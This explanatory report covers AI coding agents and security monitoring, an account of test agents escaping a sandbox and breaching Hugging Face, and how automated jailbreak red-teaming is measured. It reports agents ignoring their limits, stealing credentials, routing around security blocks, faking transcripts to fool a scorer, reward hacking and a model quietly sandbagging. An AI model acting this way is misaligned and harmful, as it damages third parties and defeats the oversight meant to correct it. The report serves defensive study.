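The most common credential rule fires when a program decrypts a web browser's saved login data. One cause was GStack, a popular add-on that lets coding agents operate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but a password thief would do the same. In a more worrying case, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a script on its saved credentials and listed the logins stored in Windows. Someone had started Claude Code with its permission checks turned off.

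Among the rules that only record activity, the largest categories were evasion, at 38.5 per cent, and the kind of communication intruders use to control a machine remotely, at 34.0 per cent. Sophos attributes these results to network calls, newly started programs and styles of command that agents and intruders share, so a result labelled "evasion" does not necessarily mean that an agent attacked the security software.

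OpenAI's Codex changed tools when Sophos' software blocked its Python download. It tried the first tool several times over ten minutes, then switched to the second within seconds of another block. Codex was looking for another way to do its task, whereas Irregular's agent attacked the protection itself. None of the examples Sophos describes shows an agent trying to turn off the endpoint software, but a single week of data from one company could easily miss rare behavior.

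### Telling a helpful agent from an intruder

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its human analysts had tagged as involving AI. Thirty-four involved real attackers, most of whom were distributing malware disguised as AI products such as Claude. In another 25, harmless developer tools had set off behavioural rules, and the other 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Sophos found no confirmed case of an AI agent running an attack with little human involvement.

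An alert about a genuine coding agent is likely to be a false alarm, even if the detection rule is very accurate. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a week and one of them is hostile. A rule that catches every hostile session and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones will produce about 101 alerts, 100 of them false. An analyst who has already dismissed 60 false alerts may not look closely at the next one.

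Even a close investigation doesn't always show whether an agent's activity is malicious. Elastic, another security company, examined a Mac on which Claude Code had sent login details to a temporary web address, made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and set the connection to restart automatically. An intruder might do all this to keep access to a machine, but a developer might do it to check a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic's analysts could not tell which explanation was right and recommended recording both.

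*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't even separate agents from ordinary software on a developer's computer. *ADR* (2026) describes one answer, a detection system that records the user's request and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Decrypting a browser's saved logins looks harmless if the user asked for a website test, but alarming if the request came from text on a web page. Such a record would have made Irregular's backup agent easy to catch, because the agent wrote that it would try to bypass the security block.

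A simpler way to reduce false alarms is to relax some rules for known agents. The Hacker News suggests basing these exceptions on the program that started the activity, the folder it works in or the reputation of what it downloads. It recommends keeping the credential rules strict, because reading stored passwords is risky whoever does it. Exempting an agent by its program name alone would be dangerous, because the exemption would still apply if the agent were hijacked. The tampered Trivy extension, for instance, tried to run the developer's own coding agents.

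### Do the same signals catch people and AI?

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Sophos' head of security, McKerchar, argued in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that the same signals catch human and AI intruders. An AI still has to exploit a flaw, steal credentials and use them to reach other machines, and defenders already watch for these steps. McKerchar thinks the main difference is speed.

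Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using AI models to attack a copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but held no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes agents that started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data for less than £150 in computing charges.

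A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had a sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

This doesn't refute McKerchar, because the advanced system caught the agents through the kind of signals that would also reveal a human attacker. AISI didn't have a human take the same steps, and the basic product might have missed a human too. But the exercise shows that defenders can use these signals only if their products collect them. AISI also has no security product to sell, unlike Sophos.

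Another weakness of McKerchar's evidence is that defenders mostly learn about the intrusions they detect, so a quiet AI intruder would not appear among the examples. McKerchar regards stealth as the main open question and thinks it will be hard for models to learn, partly because training on coding tasks doesn't reward them for avoiding detection. However, Avery did reward Dante for avoiding detection during training.

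### Limiting what an agent can reach

*Least privilege* means giving an account only the access its job requires. It worked at first on Irregular's backup server, where the agent's restricted account could not turn off Defender. The protection failed because the agent could read the password of a more powerful account.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) recommends keeping passwords and keys away from agents. When an agent needs to use a protected service, a separate program fetches the key, makes the request and returns only the result. This prevents the agent from misusing the key, but it could still misuse the service through that program, so the program should allow only a fixed set of requests.

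The case for removing stray passwords is mostly logical, since an agent can't log in with a password it doesn't have. Neither Irregular nor Lim and Neo reports a comparison without the stray password. A company also has to find all the passwords that people have left in old scripts, and agents are good at finding the ones it missed.

Companies can also give each agent its own identity. Many agents now act through an employee's login, so their activity looks to security tools like an authorized user doing authorized work, as PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* explains. With a separate login, investigators can tell from the records which actions were the agent's, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee. Microsoft sells a product for this, Entra Agent ID. Separate identities don't show whether an action was harmless, however,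 and none of these studies measures how many incidents they prevent.

### Asking a person first

The evidence for approval steps is better. Qu and colleagues compared OpenHands, an agent program that stops to ask before continuing, with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's coding agent, which are more permissive. OpenHands overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and the other three in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the program.

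The programs differ in other ways, so asking for approval may not explain the whole gap. People also get tired of answering approval requests, and developers often switch off or bypass permission checks to save time. Both the worrying Claude Code session in Sophos' data and the ambiguous one at Elastic ran with these checks off or bypassed.

An approval step has to be outside the agent's control. Otherwise, an agent that can disable Defender might also approve its own request. Sophos recommends a cryptographic check for irreversible actions instead of a button the agent could press. Each approval should also cover only one exact action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes 31 test cases for such failures, such as a file that changes after a person has approved it, or a forged or reused approval.

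A written prohibition takes less work, but its effect depends on the model. Lim and Neo also tested what agents do when a file they need to edit is locked. When the project's instructions explicitly banned getting around file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 continued in some sessions.

### Kill switches

If these measures fail, someone has to stop the agent. In November 2026, CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the company's network. At launch, it stopped agents at a gateway that their traffic passes through, and CrowdStrike said it would soon be able to stop them on the endpoint too. The announcement contains no test results.

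Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop and stopping it in time. In the AISI exercise, for example, an administrator who relied on the basic alerting product would have had no reason to shut the agent down. Speed is also a problem, since Codex moved to a new tool within seconds of being blocked.

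An automatic switch would be faster. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes one from Trust3 AI that can act when an agent's security score falls below a set level. But it would also stop harmless agents whenever their scores were wrongly low, and Sophos' 25 false alarms suggest this could happen often. PYMNTS reports that in a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, only 11 per cent said they automatically block an agent that goes beyond its job. Another 38 per cent wait for a person to approve the action, and 24 per cent only log it.

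A switch on the endpoint also works only if its software is still running. An agent with an administrator's password might disable that software first, as Irregular's agent disabled Defender. Using another machine to cut off the agent's network access avoids this weakness, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

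## Can AI agents move between machines in a real network?

AI agents have moved between machines inside real companies' networks, in some cases because a person sent them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and spread through Hugging Face's internal systems without anyone sending them there. Researchers had shown in April that a model could take over a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Hugging Face had defences that detected signs of the intrusion, but the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines before anyone cut them off.

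### Simulated networks with no defenders

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent.

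Long attacks are hard because a single failure can end them, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can make success much more likely. An agent that has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and can't retry would complete all 32 steps about 3 per cent of the time. With a 96 per cent chance per step, it would finish about 27 per cent of the time.

Real agents do better with a larger token budget, partly because they can retry. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. With 100 million, Opus 4.6 averaged 16, and the person running it needed no extra skill.

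Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems it had to get through to reach the equipment, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

AISI stressed that its ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alert. Adding these defences could change the results a great deal. If each step in the example above also had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alert that led someone to shut the agent out, the agent's chance of finishing would fall from 27 per cent to about 5 per cent.

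AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It planned to build harder ranges with endpoint detection and staff responding in real time. By December 2026, two newer models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, and the NCSC based its warning of a step change on that result. AISI's exercise on a copy of its own cloud platform included real defences, but it tested which products raised alerts, not whether anyone would respond in time.

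### Intrusions that people ordered

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and it spent ten days banning their accounts and notifying victims. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention, although people had ordered it.

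The security company Sysdig described a smaller intrusion in May 2026, which Alger (2026) reported for Security Magazine. An AI agent got into an exposed server through a flaw and found cloud credentials there. It used the credentials to find a key, used the key to reach another machine, and copied an internal database through that machine. This sequence, an ordinary case of lateral movement, took less than an hour.

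Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a larger case in which an attacker left the tactical decisions to AI agents. The agents adjusted their plans after seeing the result of each action, and they needed no previously unknown flaw. On the attacker's orders, they also left the victim an 80-page security audit listing dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports that the intrusion took under 10 hours, compared with an estimated two weeks for human operators. The attacker told the victim's negotiators that agents had carried out every stage, but an attacker demanding money has a reason to exaggerate.

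### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The OpenAI agents had no such orders. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a *flag*, secret data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. The agents also ran without the second model that can review risky actions and without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products.

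About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, away from the internet and from other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to one internal package store, run on a product called Artifactory. The agents used this store to reach each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

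Many of the tasks were probably impossible. A flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way to steal anything, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks have no intended solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model at OpenAI. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, which suggests that the agents looked for help because they were stuck.

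### How the agents found one another

On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left the first note in the package store, asking any other agent to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By late June, agents had gained administrator control of the store. Their heavy use crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

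A new message board appeared the next day. The most detailed account of it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' intermediate reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

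The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents could see the names of folders it created in the store, so it asked for help by writing its request as a folder name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part.

The agents were surprisingly organized. One with a large remaining budget assigned hundreds of tasks, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to other agents. They developed rules for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing another agent's plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But the system often failed. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

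Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a model would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get past this check. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

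### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it at first, but it got around them through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. Agents also took over a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a login. The environment gave them a more convenient base on the internet. Modal's own systems remained secure.

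The agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material about the test. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose some of its files, including credentials for the company's live systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers.

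The agents then collected credentials from each system they entered and used them to enter others. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access in several *clusters*, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. They ran commands on a total of 41 servers. They also used a stolen key to connect their outside base to Hugging Face's private network and downloaded four private collections of source code.

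SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written before the detailed reports came out, described the techniques as mundane and only the autonomy as new. This fits the movement inside Hugging Face, which relied largely on stolen credentials, but it fits the escape less well, because finding unknown flaws in widely used software is not mundane.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that most of the work fell on a single day. The records came from logs on the agents' base outside Hugging Face, so the count includes preparation as well as actions inside Hugging Face, and some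 actions may be missing.

The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of those that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Its defenders therefore can't take all the credit for ending the attack, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

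### Who noticed, and when

People or security tools noticed the agents at least five times.

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
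| 5 July | OpenAI's systems raised an alert after the package store crashed | Staff rebuilt the store, and testing resumed two days later |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted system linked several suspicious signals | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

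The June alert was the best chance to prevent the intrusion. The staff who investigated it learned that agents were using the store as both a message board and a route into the network. Yet OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still did not grasp the board's significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. They also did not assess how the company responded.

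A language model sorted through Hugging Face's security records and helped connect the signs of an attack. But TryHackMe, a security training site, says that the system did not raise the alert's severity or call the staff on duty, which delayed the response. The attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

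OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the break-in became public, only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. While staff were investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained control of a machine outside their sandbox and moved on to other machines. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access with keys left behind by earlier agents. OpenAI connected the two intrusions on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

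There is no clear evidence that endpoint security software helped stop the agents. OpenAI refers only to a "cybersecurity monitoring tool", and the alerts it describes concerned network scanning and the use of accounts. The agents read the credentials for the tool's sensors on 19 July, but OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to use them to switch the sensors off. It has since added more sensors to individual machines, which suggests that it had been missing activity there. Hugging Face says that it combined several kinds of security records but doesn't say whether they included an endpoint product. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can evade EDR, although it is strong evidence that they can move through a defended company.

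OpenAI says its current, expanded system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI designed that system after learning what to look for, and its staff had received one alert in June and let the test continue.

### When safeguards blocked the investigators

Hugging Face also wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. It started with leading commercial models, according to its first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

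Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Using the model, Hugging Face finished in hours a reconstruction that would normally have taken days. The Stack notes that the models that refused were American, while GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

METR's investigators had the same problem, even though they were working at OpenAI. The classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters. An ordinary victim can't arrange that during an attack. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it says this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A company could also apply for special access in advance, but it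 would still have to send its logs to an outside provider.

### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes an agent that "ran amok" during a security test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. Which description fits better depends partly on what the agents were trying to do.

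Hugging Face inferred from the recorded actions that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. METR instead found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, in which case there would have been no legitimate solutions to steal, and they already knew how to produce the flags. METR's explanation is more convincing because its investigators could see the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had only their actions. However, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material, and METR could not rule out that the model's account was misleading or overly charitable.

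On any of these accounts, the agents were still trying to pass a hacking test, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that might have restrained them. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common over part of the research model's training.

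But the agents did not do what the test asked. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Irregular's agents had instructions that encouraged them to push past obstacles, whereas these agents ignored a clear limit. METR found that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway.

The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. They developed a method for making a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests of it. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. But one agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a misleading description that a person might have read.

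Some agents volunteered for experiments to help the group learn more about the scorer, even though the experiments would probably ruin their own tasks. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those that had little budget left or whose records already showed cheating. One agent hesitated because it still had budget, then reasoned that the benefit to the others justified the sacrifice. Simple score-seeking can't explain this. METR attributes it partly to a general inclination to help other agents, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

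The agents were therefore "rogue" in that they knowingly broke their instructions, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they turned against OpenAI or wanted to cause damage. OpenAI more accurately calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

The test conditions also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its commercial products. The tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. In a separate check, the reviewing model from those products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. But these measures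 offer little protection against someone who runs a comparable model without them, as a criminal would.

The word "rogue" also draws attention away from the people who ran the test. Schneier asked why authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer-crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris Worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a laboratory. A prosecutor might struggle to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. Negligence is easier to argue, because OpenAI's staff knew two weeks before the attack that agents were using the package store to get into the network, and they let the test continue.

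## What does automated red-teaming prove about safety?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well its models could hack. Developers run such tests partly to decide whether a model is safe to release, and automation lets them try far more attacks than people could write. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this attacker didn't find a weakness with the method and number of tries it used.

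Suppose a cyclist asks a friend to test a new bicycle lock with a hairpin. If the friend opens it, the cyclist knows the lock is bad. If the friend gives up after an hour, the cyclist knows only that the lock resisted one person with a hairpin, and a thief may bring bolt cutters.

### Defences that had passed their tests

Nasr and colleagues collected 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. Those tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and adapted it. Their success rate was above 90 per cent against most of the 12.

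Meta SecAlign, the hardened model that *Claudini*'s agents also attacked, let through 2 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96 per cent of the adapted ones. Another defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since hidden instructions probably caused them. A search program beat it 76 per cent of the time without details of how MELON worked, and 95 per cent with them.

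These rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and some of their attackers could see how confident a detector was in each verdict, which an outsider often can't. The researchers also think detectors are worth having because they stop careless attackers. But the designers' near-zero rates didn't show what a determined attacker could do.

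*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar gap. CAISI tested agents running on a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing prompt injection worked 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks on some of the test's tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time.

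The two tests used the same model and differed only in the attacks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack still provides some evidence, and statistics can show how much. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval) is:

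1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

In July 2026, the security nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cybersecurity. It ran 1,000 attacks on each model, randomly assembled from more than 60 published techniques, and another 500 guided by experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

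For the 1,000 random attacks, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, another 1,000 attacks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. The limit applies only to attacks assembled in the same way from the same techniques, and doesn't cover a technique that nobody has published.

FAR.AI's failures against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are still informative, because the same search broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hundreds of times. If it had failed against all four models, the method itself might have been useless. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI can say only that the cost is above $14,200.

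### People and programs find different weaknesses

Resistance to human testers is weak evidence of resistance to automated attacks. An automated attack in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* got past Anthropic's classifiers, against which human red-teamers had only one full success in more than 3,700 hours.

A motivated crowd can also find attacks that one program misses. When Nasr and colleagues tested both on the same set of defences and tasks, their search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the people in their competition succeeded 100 per cent of the time. But the competition offered $20,000 in prizes, and a task counted as beaten if any participant beat it. The 97 per cent in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues also came from pooling results in this way. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, and GPT-Red has since outdone human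 red-teamers.

Combining automation with expert guidance may work best. FAR.AI's random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half as many expert-guided attacks produced 385 and 231, which is about 12 times as many per attack for Grok and 26 times as many for Gemini. The experts were choosing among published techniques, so their advantage came from knowing which ones to combine.

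### Deciding whether an attack worked

A reported success proves a weakness only if the attack actually worked, and attackers can learn to fool the judge that scores them. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacker model raised its score by repeating a piece of text many times, because the target then tended to echo it. The high score gave almost no information about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

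Some models cheat in this way much more often than others. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester who uses a model with a high rate as an attacker will probably have to throw out many of its claimed successes.

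Checking a judge's reported successes by hand removes false positives but doesn't find the jailbreaks the judge missed. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, of which 20 work. The judge flags half of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the failures. A person can read all of the roughly 110 flagged attempts and discard the 100 or so false ones, but the other ten real jailbreaks are among the 9,890 or so unread exchanges. The errors that remain after checking therefore tend to make the target look safer than it is.

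Testers also set different thresholds for a successful attack. FAR.AI announced that Fable 5 "did not fail once", while Franco's attackers, using the branching search TAP, got harmful answers from it on 5.0 per cent of requests. The attacks differed, but the results would be compatible even if they hadn't, because FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on most of the requests in a subject, while Franco counted each request separately. Franco's figure is therefore more relevant to whether a criminal could get a single harmful answer, and FAR.AI's result to whether one could get dependable help.

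### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Most success rates count every successful attack equally, however much harm it does. Suppose a tester plants two instructions in the inboxes of two email assistants, one to send a stranger a birthday greeting and the other to send the stranger the user's tax return. The first assistant sends the greeting 90 per cent of the time and the tax return 10 per cent. The second sends the greeting 10 per cent of the time and the tax return 90 per cent. Both have an average rate of 50 per cent, but the second is far more dangerous because it leaks the tax return nine times as often.

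CAISI's attacks covered five tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. Attacks that ran a malicious program succeeded often and were serious. Those that stole large amounts of data succeeded less often but would have done far more harm than the email. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 per cent. If every try had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working.

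The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. It gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, and the score for how much capability an attacker gains matters most, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools scores 0 for gain, and ease of use can't offset that 0. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

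Anthropic published a similar draft in July, with an example that shows how the grade depends on the date. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest grade.

Amazon found that it could jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 by presenting a red-teaming exercise as a request to fix code. The US government responded by restricting exports of Fable 5 and the related Mythos model, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Techzine agreed but admitted that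 it knew few of the details.

The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about how severe the jailbreak was. It was very easy to use, which is alarming if ease of use matters by itself. But it would get the lowest grade under either draft framework if it really gave attackers nothing new.

The weak point in Anthropic's argument is its "if" condition. Other models could find the flaws that Fable 5 found in this demonstration, but that doesn't show what else the same rewording could have got from Fable 5. On harder code, it might have revealed flaws that no other model could find. The same asymmetry applies here, since a demonstration can prove that a jailbreak is serious but can't easily prove that it is minor. Anthropic's draft accounts for this only partly, because it scores how many kinds of task a jailbreak works on, but the scoring ends before this counts if the gain is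 zero.

It also matters who grades jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes from experience at FAR.AI that developers listen to jailbreak reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. A shared scale would make these disputes easier to follow. But the Forum's members are developers themselves, and a low grade for a jailbreak of their own model saves them money and embarrassment.

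### Open and closed models

How much a jailbreak helps attackers depends on what help they can already get, much of which comes from open-weight models. In September 2026, Scale AI sent six models 1,849 prompts that people had written to get help with cyberattacks. A model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, giving such answers to 44 per cent of the prompts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that every leading closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its parameters private, stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two stayed below 1 per cent.

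The 44 per cent rate is stronger evidence of danger than the 1 per cent rate is of safety. Hundreds of usable answers prove that the open-weight model helps attackers. The low rates show only that two closed models resisted single messages written in advance, and an attacker who adapts over a long conversation might do much better. One open-weight model also can't represent all of them. Scale, which ran the tests, sells red-teaming to the companies whose models it tests.

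Gray Swan's tracker shows a similar pattern for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable.

A company can use these results to pick a model for its own agents that is hard to hijack. The results are less reassuring for the public, because a criminal can choose the most compliant model. If an open-weight model will write a port scanner, a tool that looks for ways into a network, a closed model's refusal to write one mainly inconveniences students and security staff. Refusals protect people when the closed model could do something harmful that the open ones can't.

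A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it refuses too much. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and write four versions of each topic to see whether a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

### When the attacker holds back

Automated red-teaming also relies on the attacking model actually trying. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker sometimes refused openly, and a tester can at least count those refusals. OpenAI has since found a model that did worse work on safety research without saying so.

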